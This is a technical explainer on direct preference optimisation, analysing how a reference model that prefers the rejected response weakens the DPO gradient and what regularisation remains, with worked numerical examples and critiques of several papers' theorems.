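# Direct preference optimisation when the reference model prefers the rejected response: the weakened gradient and the remaining regularisation

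## How DPO uses a frozen reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which response people judged better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high scores. DPO needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, but it does need a second language model, the reference model, whose weights stay fixed during training. The loss depends on how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

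In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, and that it took them until about that autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked. In the paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still use DPO in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, where they apply it to models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and pair a stronger model's correct answer with an incorrect one.

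### Preference pairs and the probability of a response

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model generates both responses and human labellers pick one. If several people rate the same pair, the majority decides. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that most public datasets either have a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. The label therefore usually doesn't show how close the decision was.

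Before DPO, developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on example responses. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in each example. SFT doesn't compare responses, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, even a model trained on the chosen responses learns nothing from them about how they compare with the rejected ones. One copy of the SFT model then becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, and a frozen copy becomes the reference.

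The reference model often matches the data less closely than this suggests. Developers like to reuse public preference datasets, whose responses may come from a different model. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs from an unidentified large model and had no matching SFT model, so they made a reference by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an off-the-shelf model, on only the chosen responses.

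DPO works with the probability of a whole response. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the response is the product of these. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, so each further token can only lower the total. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-probability of about −69 (natural logarithms, as throughout) and a 150-token response about −104. The difference of 35 comes from length alone. This matters for preference data because the chosen response is usually the longer one, as Chen and colleagues remark. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove the effect, but they doubt that the result means much in practice, since it is unclear how to sample text from a length-normalised likelihood.

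In this literature, saying that a model "prefers" one response to another means only that it assigns the first a higher probability.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far two models differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference πref is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ πref) = E[log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

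The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt had only two possible responses, and the reference gave each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gave them 0.9 and 0.1 would have a KL divergence of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Let r(x, y) be a reward, a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. The policy should collect high reward without straying far from the reference:

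maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model may get high scores for bad responses. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

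This problem has an exact solution. Writing the KL divergence as an average and dividing everything by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise E[log π(y|x) − log(πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression is almost a KL divergence between π and the quantity inside the second logarithm. That quantity is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs this and changes the objective only by log Z(x), which the policy cannot influence. What remains is a true KL divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

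πopt(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If one response earns 0.2 more reward than another, then at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summarisation, the factor is only about 1.5.

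Nobody can compute πopt directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The step that makes DPO work is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(πopt(y|x) / πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore defines a reward function, in which the reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. They also prove that writing rewards this way excludes no preferences of the kind considered here, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one reward of the log-ratio form.

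To connect rewards to labels, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the difference in reward:

p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction, which removes the intractable sum Z(x).

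DPO now puts the trainable policy πθ (θ stands for its weights) in the place of πopt and fits it by maximum likelihood, so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log(πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x)) − β log(πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x)))

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Training needs only the fixed set of pairs and the log-probabilities of each response under the two models. The loss has no separate KL term, and its form alone doesn't determine how strongly β and the reference still restrain the policy in practice.

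### The two margins

The loss compares policy with reference, response by response. Regrouping the same four log-probabilities so that each model is compared with itself gives an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define a policy margin and a reference margin:

Δθ = log(πθ(y⁺|x) / πθ(y⁻|x))

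The reference margin is the same log-ratio under the frozen model:

Δref = log(πref(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁻|x))

A positive margin means that the model in question prefers the chosen response, and a negative one that it prefers the rejected response. The loss becomes

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref))

The difference Δθ − Δref is the relative margin. The code in the DPO paper already computes the loss in this way.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −112, so Δref = 2. After some training, the policy gives them −108 and −114, so Δθ = 6 and the relative margin is 6 − 2 = 4. At β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.4), or about 0.51. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 for the rejected one, so their difference is also 0.4.

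Because the reference model is frozen, Δref is constant for each pair. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, as in the experiments of Cai and colleagues, so Δθ initially equals Δref and the relative margin is zero. Every pair therefore starts with the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69), whether the model strongly prefers the chosen response or the rejected one.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. Lambert warns that this is a subtle risk of the method.

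The closed-form optimum also has a compact version in these terms, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use as the starting point of their analysis. The margin of the optimal policy is

Δopt = Δref + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β

The optimum inherits the reference's margin and adds to it the difference in reward, scaled by 1/β.

### The gradient weight

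Training changes the policy's weights along the negative gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Here z = β(Δθ − Δref), and since Δref is constant, only Δθ contributes a gradient of its own:

∇loss = −β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) · ∇Δθ

The factor ∇Δθ is the gradient of log πθ(y⁺|x) minus that of log πθ(y⁻|x). It sets the direction of the update, towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The reference enters only through the gradient weight σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), a number between 0 and 1 that scales the update for the pair. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. With β = 0.1, it rises to 0.88 if the relative margin Δθ − Δref drops to −20, and falls to 0.12 if the margin climbs to 20.

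Rafailov and colleagues read the weight as a measure of error. It is large where the implicit reward rates the rejected response above the chosen one, and they describe it as reflecting "how incorrectly the implicit reward model orders the completions". They considered it important, because in their experiments a naive version of the method without the weight could make the language model degenerate. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the main text of their paper, since the derivation in the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected terms.)

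Lambert labels the same factor "how wrong" and explains that it grows when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. This is a fair description if "ranks" refers to the implicit reward, but readers could easily think it refers to the policy's own probabilities, in which case it can be false.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

There are two ways to score a policy on preference pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability (Δθ > 0). Reward accuracy is the share on which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which measures the policy relative to the reference model (Δθ > Δref).

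Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy disagree in an example from Yuan and colleagues, where Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1. The reference model makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one (e³), and training has cut the ratio to about 2.7 (e¹). The relative margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, but it counts as an error for ranking accuracy because the policy still makes the rejected response more probable. Conversely, with Δref = 3 and Δθ = 1, the policy ranks the pair correctly, but its implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

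Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice than reward accuracy because the finished model's answers are sampled from the policy. The reference takes no part in generation, so an improvement relative to it matters only to the extent that it shows up in the policy's own probabilities. They do not present ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and it should be interpreted with some caution, since a deployed model will seldom produce either response of a training pair word for word. Unlike reward accuracy, which depends on the policy's ratio to the reference, ranking accuracy still describes the distribution from which answers are sampled.

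When the reference already ranks a pair correctly, the two measures cause little trouble. Chen and colleagues prove that if Δref is zero or positive and the loss on the pair is at most 0.6, the policy also ranks the pair correctly, because a loss below log 2 means that Δθ exceeds Δref. This argument fails for a pair with a negative reference margin, which Yuan and colleagues call pessimistic. Δθ starts below zero for such a pair, and the loss drops below log 2 as soon as Δθ rises above Δref, even if Δθ is still far below zero. The weight on the pair's updates starts to shrink at the same point, so the remaining gradient may not be enough to raise Δθ to zero.

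## Theory: how a negative reference margin shrinks the gradient

If the reference margin of a pair is −40, the reference model makes the rejected response e⁴⁰ times as probable as the chosen one. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an average difference of 0.2 per token produces this margin when both responses are 200 tokens long. Yang and colleagues found that reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69 when the reference model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, so a margin of −40 is well within the ordinary range.

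### One pessimistic pair through training

A policy that starts as a copy of the reference begins at Δθ = −40. At the first step, DPO gives this pessimistic pair a weight of 0.5, the same as every other pair.

The trouble comes later. Every update that raises Δθ also raises the relative margin, so the weight falls while the policy still strongly prefers the rejected response. By the time Δθ reaches zero, the relative margin has grown to 40. In general, the weight at the point where the ranking becomes correct is

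σ(−β(0 − Δref)) = σ(βΔref)

For a pessimistic pair this is always below 0.5, and it gets closer to zero the more strongly the reference prefers the rejected response. The table shows the pair with Δref = −40 at two common values of β.

| Policy margin Δθ | Relative margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 | Loss at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
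| −20 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.45 | 0.598 |
| 0 (tie) | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.513 |

At β = 0.1, the weight falls to about a quarter of its initial value halfway to the tie, and to about 1/28 at the tie. At β = 0.01, it falls by only a fifth by the tie.

Yuan and colleagues call this fading "premature satisfaction". The weight in any logistic loss shrinks as a pair improves, which is normally desirable because it leaves more of the update to pairs that still need it. It is premature here because DPO measures improvement from Δref, which is far below zero for this pair. A reference-free loss uses only the policy margin, so its weight is σ(−βΔθ). At β = 0.1, that weight is 0.98 when Δθ = −40, 0.88 at −20 and 0.5 at 0. It also shrinks as the pair improves, but it stays above 0.5 while the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

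The weight depends only on how far the policy's margin Δθ has moved from the reference margin Δref. If training raises Δθ by 20 on both the pair with Δref = −40 and one with Δref = +40, both end up with a weight of 0.12 at β = 0.1, although the policy still prefers the rejected response in the first pair and preferred the chosen response in the second from the start.

### Why β matters as much as the margin

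In their example with Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1, Yuan and colleagues set β = 1, which gives a weight of σ(−2), or about 0.119. That β is 10 to 100 times as large as in their training runs, where they chose between 0.01 and 0.1. With the same two margins, the weight is 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01, only slightly below the 0.5 it would be if the margins were equal.

The example shows the shape of the effect correctly but is misleading about which pairs it concerns. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −3 still has a weight of 0.43 when it reaches the tie, so that margin is not yet a serious obstacle. The weight falls to 0.119 only when the relative margin reaches 20 at β = 0.1, or 200 at β = 0.01.

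What decides the size of the effect is the product β|Δref|. If it is much smaller than 1, the weight at the tie is close to 0.5 − β|Δref|/4 and the fading is mild. If it is much larger than 1, the weight at the tie is close to exp(−β|Δref|) and the pair loses nearly all its influence. Yuan and colleagues write that the gradient "shrinks exponentially" once the relative margin is positive, and they support this with the bound

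σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) ≤ exp(−β(Δθ − Δref))

The bound is correct but loose when the exponent is small. In the last row of the table at β = 0.01, the upper bound is 0.67, while the true weight is 0.40 and has declined almost linearly.

In the run that compares DPO with their modified loss under otherwise identical settings, they used β = 0.01. At that value, a pair whose reference margin is one standard deviation below zero, using Yang and colleagues' standard deviation (Δref = −46.69), would have a weight of about 0.39 at the tie. A weight as low as 0.119 would require a reference margin of −200, more than four standard deviations below zero. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different reference models and different versions of the preference data. Still, unless the margins in that run were spread far more widely than Yang and colleagues', premature satisfaction can only have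 been mild for most pairs.

A small β also shrinks the gradient directly, because β multiplies the weight in the gradient of the DPO loss. This factor is the same for every pair, so it changes the overall size of the update but not how much one pair counts relative to another.

### How far the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues arrive at the same effect from the loss instead of the gradient. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a single pair. It uses the log-ratio c = log πref(y⁻|x) − log πref(y⁺|x), which is the reference margin with its sign reversed, so that c is positive when the reference prefers the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

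loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The loss is −log σ(β(Δθ + c)), which strictly decreases as Δθ rises. It is therefore at or below −log σ(βc) exactly when Δθ is at least zero, which means the ranking is correct if we count a tie as correct.

For a pessimistic pair, c equals |Δref| and the threshold becomes

log(1 + exp(−β|Δref|))

With Δref = −40, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.018 before the ranking flips at β = 0.1, but only to 0.513 at β = 0.01. The loss can be misleading on its own. In the middle row of the table, at β = 0.1, it has fallen by more than 80%, to 0.127, but the policy still makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as probable as the chosen one.

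The theorem also covers pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. For Δref = +40 and β = 0.1 the threshold is 4.02, so the pair stays correctly ranked even if its loss rises to nearly six times its starting value. The same loss, say 0.5, can therefore belong to a correctly or an incorrectly ranked pair, depending on the reference margin.

Chen and colleagues' threshold and Yuan and colleagues' gradient weight describe the same fact, because the DPO weight for any pair equals 1 − exp(−loss). When the loss is small, the weight and the loss are nearly equal, which is why 0.018 appears twice in the last row of the table. A pair that needs a very low loss to flip therefore has almost no gradient left by the time it flips.

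Chen and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a wrong ranking can be "virtually impossible" for DPO to reverse, even if the reference model's error is mild. Whether that is true depends on what counts as mild. For the threshold to fall below 0.1, βc must exceed about 2.25, which means a reference margin below −2.25 at β = 1, below −22.5 at β = 0.1 and below −225 at β = 0.01. In their experiments, they searched over β values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, and used 0.1 for Llama 2 7B. At β = 10, a margin of −3 would put the threshold around 10⁻¹³, and "virtually impossible" would be fair. At β = 0.1, the same margin requires the loss to fall to 0.55, which isn't demanding.

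Applying the result requires only the reference model's log-probabilities, so a developer can identify the difficult pairs before any training. Chen and colleagues examined such pairs in a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected, using Pythia-2.8B as the model. The difficult pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, as one would expect if large margins come from small differences that accumulate over many tokens. They also noticed that the labels on the easy pairs tended to be less ambiguous, so some of the difficulty may lie in the data and not in the loss.

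The theorem specifies the level the loss must reach, but not how long training takes to reach it. Chen and colleagues call their analysis optimisation-agnostic for this reason.

### The region between the reference margin and zero

Yang and colleagues give a name to the stretch that a pessimistic pair has to cross. Their undesirable solution space is the set of policies for which

Δref < Δθ < 0

In this region the policy still prefers the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference does, so the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy. The definition is stated for policies, but the condition applies to each pair separately, so one policy can be inside the region for some pairs and outside it for others.

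Their Proposition 3.4 has two parts: the region is not empty when Δref < −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β, and the gradient for policies inside it progressively weakens as Δθ approaches zero, which makes the region difficult to leave. The condition in the first part is stronger than necessary. Under that condition, the KL-regularised optimum itself prefers the rejected response, but as their proof shows, any policy with a margin between Δref and zero belongs to the region, and such margins exist whenever Δref is negative. The second part follows from the formula for the weight, which is below 0.5 everywhere in the region and declines as Δθ rises.

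Just before the proposition, Yang and colleagues also state that the gradient is small when the reference margin is sufficiently negative. For a policy that starts as a copy of the reference, this is wrong at the start of training, when the weight is 0.5 even at Δref = −400. An appendix to the paper gives the correct sequence. At step zero no pair is in the region, because no policy margin exceeds its reference margin yet. Pessimistic pairs enter the region as training raises their policy margins and leave when those margins pass zero.

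The statement does hold if the policy starts from a model other than the reference. This can happen when a developer replaces the usual reference with another model without also starting the policy from it. If Δθ is initially zero and the new reference has Δref = −40, the weight is 0.018 from the first step at β = 0.1.

### A negative target margin

Yang and colleagues offer a geometric reading that makes the problem easy to see. Ranking systems in information retrieval often use the hinge loss

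max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the better and the worse item and m is a target margin. The loss is positive until the better item leads by m, and zero from then on. Proposition 5.1 in Yang and colleagues shows that DPO approaches this form when β becomes very large:

(1/β) · DPO loss → max(0, Δref − Δθ) as β → ∞

The scores are the policy's log-probabilities, and the target margin m is Δref. The limit follows from writing the left-hand side as log(1 + exp(βa))/β, where a = Δref − Δθ. As β grows, this expression tends to a if a is positive, because the exponential dominates, and to 0 if a is negative, because the exponential vanishes.

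A ranking loss normally has a target margin of zero or more, but DPO's target is negative on a pessimistic pair. With Δref = −40, the hinge loss can reach zero while the rejected response is still almost e⁴⁰ times as probable as the chosen one. Clipping the reference margin at zero is the obvious fix if DPO is viewed as a ranking loss.

The hinge is the limit of the scaled DPO loss as β grows, and the values of β in use are far from that limit. At finite β, the scaled loss lies above the hinge by at most log 2/β, which is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 0.01. The gap is largest at the corner, where training starts. The corner is also rounded, with the weight falling from 0.88 to 0.12 over an increase of 4/β in the relative margin, which is 40 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.01. For the pair with Δref = −40, the hinge is a rough but usable approximation to DPO at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the rounded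 corner is ten times as wide as the increase of 40 that would bring the policy's margin to zero, and it is misleading to think of Δref as a target at which DPO stops.

### Whether the policy gets trapped

In the proof of their Proposition 3.4, Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy "remains trapped in the preference-violating region while the loss continues to decrease". In the hinge limit this would be literally true, since the gradient is zero as soon as Δθ exceeds Δref. For DPO at any finite β it is not. The weight on a pair with a single label is σ of a finite number, which is never zero, and the gradient always favours a higher Δθ. Yang and colleagues say so themselves elsewhere in the appendix, where they observe that the loss always pushes Δθ upwards and that its optimum lies at infinity. No point in their undesirable solution space is a solution in the sense of minimising the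 loss on such a pair. (If the dataset contains the same pair with both labels, the opposing gradients do balance at a finite Δθ, which can be negative.)

A related loss shows what a real trap looks like. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

(Δθ − Δref − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a positive constant. The loss pulls Δθ towards Δref + 1/(2τ) from both sides and has no gradient once it gets there. Chen and colleagues prove that if Δref is below −1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss ranks the pair incorrectly. With τ = 0.1 and Δref = −40, training would end at Δθ = −35, and further steps wouldn't help.

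Yang and colleagues also expect many DPO pairs to get stuck just below Δθ = 0, but the formula gives no reason for this, because the DPO loss has no threshold at zero. For Δref = −40 and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.029 at Δθ = −5, 0.018 at zero and 0.011 at Δθ = 5. Progress keeps slowing as Δθ rises, and where a pair ends up depends on Δref, β and the length of the run.

How slow it gets can be estimated with a simplified model. Suppose training consists of this one pair, with plain gradient descent in small steps, and that the squared length of ∇Δθ stays constant. Each step then raises Δθ in proportion to the weight. With x = β|Δref|, the number of steps needed to reach the tie is proportional to x + eˣ − 1. If the weight had stayed at 0.5 throughout, it would be proportional to 2x. The fading therefore lengthens the journey by a factor of

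(x + eˣ − 1)/(2x)

For Δref = −40, the factor is 1.1 at β = 0.01 and 7.2 at β = 0.1. For Δref = −100 and β = 0.1, it is about 1,100. "Trapped" is therefore an exaggeration for a pair like the one in the table, but at β = 0.1 it is roughly accurate for a pair about two standard deviations from the mean in Yang and colleagues' data.

Real training differs from this model in its optimiser. Yuan and colleagues used AdamW, and Chen and colleagues used RMSProp for DPO. Both divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so if the weights of all pairs fell together, the optimiser would make up for part of the decline. Under such an optimiser, a pessimistic pair contributes little to the update when its weight is low relative to the other pairs in its batch, for instance 0.018 where most of the others are still at 0.4.

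Most runs are also short. Yuan and colleagues trained for a single pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, or fewer than 500 updates, so each pair contributed its own gradient only once. Before then, only updates on other pairs could have moved its policy margin. A pair in the first batch therefore had a weight of exactly 0.5, whatever its reference margin. In such a run, premature satisfaction affects later pairs, after training on similar examples has already partly raised their policy margins. Late pairs also have less effect because the cosine schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end.

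The description of one pair receiving repeated updates better fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, which trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B for five passes over the data. Ranking accuracy eventually improved substantially, as expected if progress is slow but not blocked, but only long after the models began to overfit. Most of these runs reached their lowest validation loss by the end of the first pass, so a developer who kept that checkpoint would never see the later improvement.

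## Theory: what the reference model still regularises

Whether the fading gradient on a pessimistic pair is a fault depends on what margin the policy should have after training. At the optimum of the objective behind DPO, the margin is Δopt = Δref + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β, which is still negative if the reference prefers the rejected response strongly enough. The objective therefore does not require the policy to rank every pair correctly.

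### How large an error the optimum corrects

Chen and colleagues express this optimum in terms of raters instead of rewards. Let α be the probability that a person prefers the chosen response. Under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in reward is log(α/(1 − α)), which leads to their Theorem 3.1:

πopt(y⁺|x) / πopt(y⁻|x) = (πref(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁻|x)) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

In terms of margins, this is Δopt = Δref + log(α/(1 − α))/β. If 70% of raters prefer the chosen response (α = 0.7), the log-odds are log(7/3), or 0.85. The optimal margin is then 8.5 nats above the reference margin at β = 0.1 and 85 nats above it at β = 0.01 (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that, the optimal policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

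| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Largest reference error overturned at β = 0.1 (nats) | Largest reference error overturned at β = 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 41 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 85 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 139 |
| 90% | 22 | 220 |
| 99% | 46 | 460 |

For the pair with Δref = −40 from the previous section, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if more than 98% of people prefer it. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 60%.

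As a rough calculation, suppose that reference margins across a dataset follow a normal distribution around zero, with the standard deviation of 46.69 that Yang and colleagues measured, and that 70% of people would agree with each label. The optimum would then correct about 14% of the pessimistic pairs at β = 0.1 and about 93% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the objective itself would therefore keep DPO from repairing most ranking errors.

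The gradient weight is what brings training to this optimum. Suppose many people label the same pair, so that a share α of the labels favours y⁺ and the rest favour y⁻. With z = β(Δθ − Δref), the labels for y⁺ push Δθ up with weight σ(−z), and the labels for y⁻ push it down with weight σ(z). The net push is

α σ(−z) − (1 − α) σ(z) = α − σ(z)

The expected gradient vanishes when σ(z) = α, where the weight on the labels for y⁺ has fallen to 1 − α. If 70% of the labels prefer y⁺, training should stop at a weight of 0.3. With Δref = −40 and β = 0.1, this happens at Δθ = −31.5, well before the policy reaches the tie at Δθ = 0, where the weight would be 0.018. The gradient therefore fades when it should for the KL-regularised objective, and too early only if the goal is ranking accuracy.

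Ranking accuracy is a doubtful goal when a large margin comes mainly from length. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are short and half are long. There are e⁴⁰ times as many possible long answers, so each one is e⁴⁰ times less probable than each short one. If 70% of people prefer any long answer to any short one, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The policy would nearly always write a long answer, as people prefer, but its ranking accuracy on pairs of a long and a short answer would be zero because each long answer would still be less probable than each short one.

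This defence doesn't apply to every pessimistic pair. If the reference model puts e⁴⁰ times as much probability on bad answers as a group as on good ones, a factor of 4,800 makes almost no difference, and the policy will keep generating bad answers.

Chen and colleagues used their theorem to estimate how often the optimum would rank real pairs correctly. They used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses, because they needed several human ratings per pair. For four chat models, across a range of β values, the optimum would have ranked between 67% and 100% of pairs correctly, with medians between 93% and 99%. The models actually ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly.

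The estimates for the optimum are probably too high. Where every rater agreed, α was 1 and the formula gave infinity, so Chen and colleagues substituted a value just below 1. That value lets the optimum overturn very large errors in the reference model's ranking, although a few raters can easily agree by chance on a pair that would divide a larger group. The models also may not have trained on those pairs. The gap between the optimum and the trained models is wide enough that these problems may not explain all of it, but it does not measure how far DPO falls short of its own objective.

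### Whether DPO and RLHF share this optimum

Chen and colleagues derive the formula once from the DPO loss and once from the RLHF objective, and they arrive at the same optimum without any condition on Δref. Yang and colleagues deny that the two methods agree in general. According to their Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

Δref > −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β

for every pair in the data. This is the same as requiring Δopt > 0, so that RLHF's optimal policy prefers every chosen response. They call the requirement DPO's implicit assumption.

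The disputed step in the derivation puts β(Δopt − Δref) in the place of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β(Δopt − Δref))

This substitution follows from the closed form of the optimum, whatever the sign of Δopt. The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when Δopt exceeds Δref, even if Δopt is negative. This happens whenever the chosen response has the higher reward. With Δref = −40, β = 0.1 and 70% agreement, Δopt is −31.5 and the formula gives σ(0.1 × 8.5) = 0.7, which matches the agreement rate. Rafailov and colleagues correctly state no condition on the sign of the policy margin in their derivation.

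In the main text, Yang and colleagues motivate their assumption with the weaker inequality, Δopt > Δref, but formalise it as Δopt > 0. They concede in an appendix that the substitution holds regardless of the sign, and say the assumption is needed instead to make the DPO and RLHF objectives equivalent. DPO's loss always pushes Δθ upwards and has its optimum at infinity, whereas RLHF's optimum is finite and can be negative.

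That difference exists regardless of the sign of Δopt. On a pair with Δref = +40, RLHF's optimum under the same assumptions is 48.5, but DPO's loss still pushes Δθ towards infinity if the only label favours y⁺.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 has the same gap. To show that the objectives differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's optimum, raise the margin slightly and find that the DPO loss falls. Their calculation uses only the fact that Δopt − Δref equals the reward difference divided by β. This is true of every pair, so the argument applies equally when the condition holds. The other half of the proof, meant to show that the objectives agree under the condition, treats RLHF's optimum as the maximum-likelihood solution. This is correct if the labels occur in their true proportions, but not if every label favours y⁺. The proof also uses the strict convexity of the loss,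 which makes any minimum unique but does not ensure that one exists.

With β = 0.1 and 70% agreement, raising a policy's margin by 10 from the RLHF optimum has opposite effects on the DPO loss in the two cases. If all the labels favour y⁺, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.15, so the RLHF optimum does not minimise the DPO loss. If 30% of the labels favour y⁻, the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.70, as expected when a policy leaves the optimum. These values are the same for Δref = −40 and Δref = +40 because the loss depends only on the relative margin.

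DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum for every pair when the labels come in their true proportions, but never when the data contain only one label per pair. Chen and colleagues assume true proportions in their theorem, and they are right about that case. Yang and colleagues found a real divergence but attribute it to the wrong cause.

Their further reply, in Appendix F, concerns transparency. They accept that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected response when their condition fails, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But they argue that an RLHF developer who dislikes the result can adjust β or improve the reward model, while DPO optimises a different objective "with no indication in the loss curve that anything is wrong".

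The DPO loss can be low even when the policy ranks a pair wrongly, but RLHF's usual curves of reward and KL divergence don't show how the policy ranks a particular pair either. DPO is arguably easier to monitor, because each training step already computes the policy's log-probabilities for both responses, so a developer can record Δθ with almost no extra computation. The remaining issue is the choice of goal. A developer who wants the chosen response to rank higher even where the KL-regularised optimum ranks it lower has to add that requirement to the objective, whether they use DPO or RLHF.

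### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is usually no shared optimum. The data then look as if α were 1, and the log-odds in Theorem 3.1 become infinite. For any β and Δref, the loss keeps falling as Δθ grows, so no finite Δθ minimises it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

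In the RLHF objective, a larger β brings the optimum closer to the reference. In DPO with single labels, a larger β only reduces how far the policy has to move to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires a relative margin of 46 at β = 0.1 and of 460 at β = 0.01. At either β, training for longer moves the policy further from the reference.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's verdict as a preference that everyone shares. If 70% of people prefer one response, 30% of single labels will mark the less popular response as chosen. On those pairs, the loss pushes the policy without limit towards the response that most people would reject. A reference model that prefers the "rejected" response may be ranking such a pair correctly, in which case the fading gradient helps.

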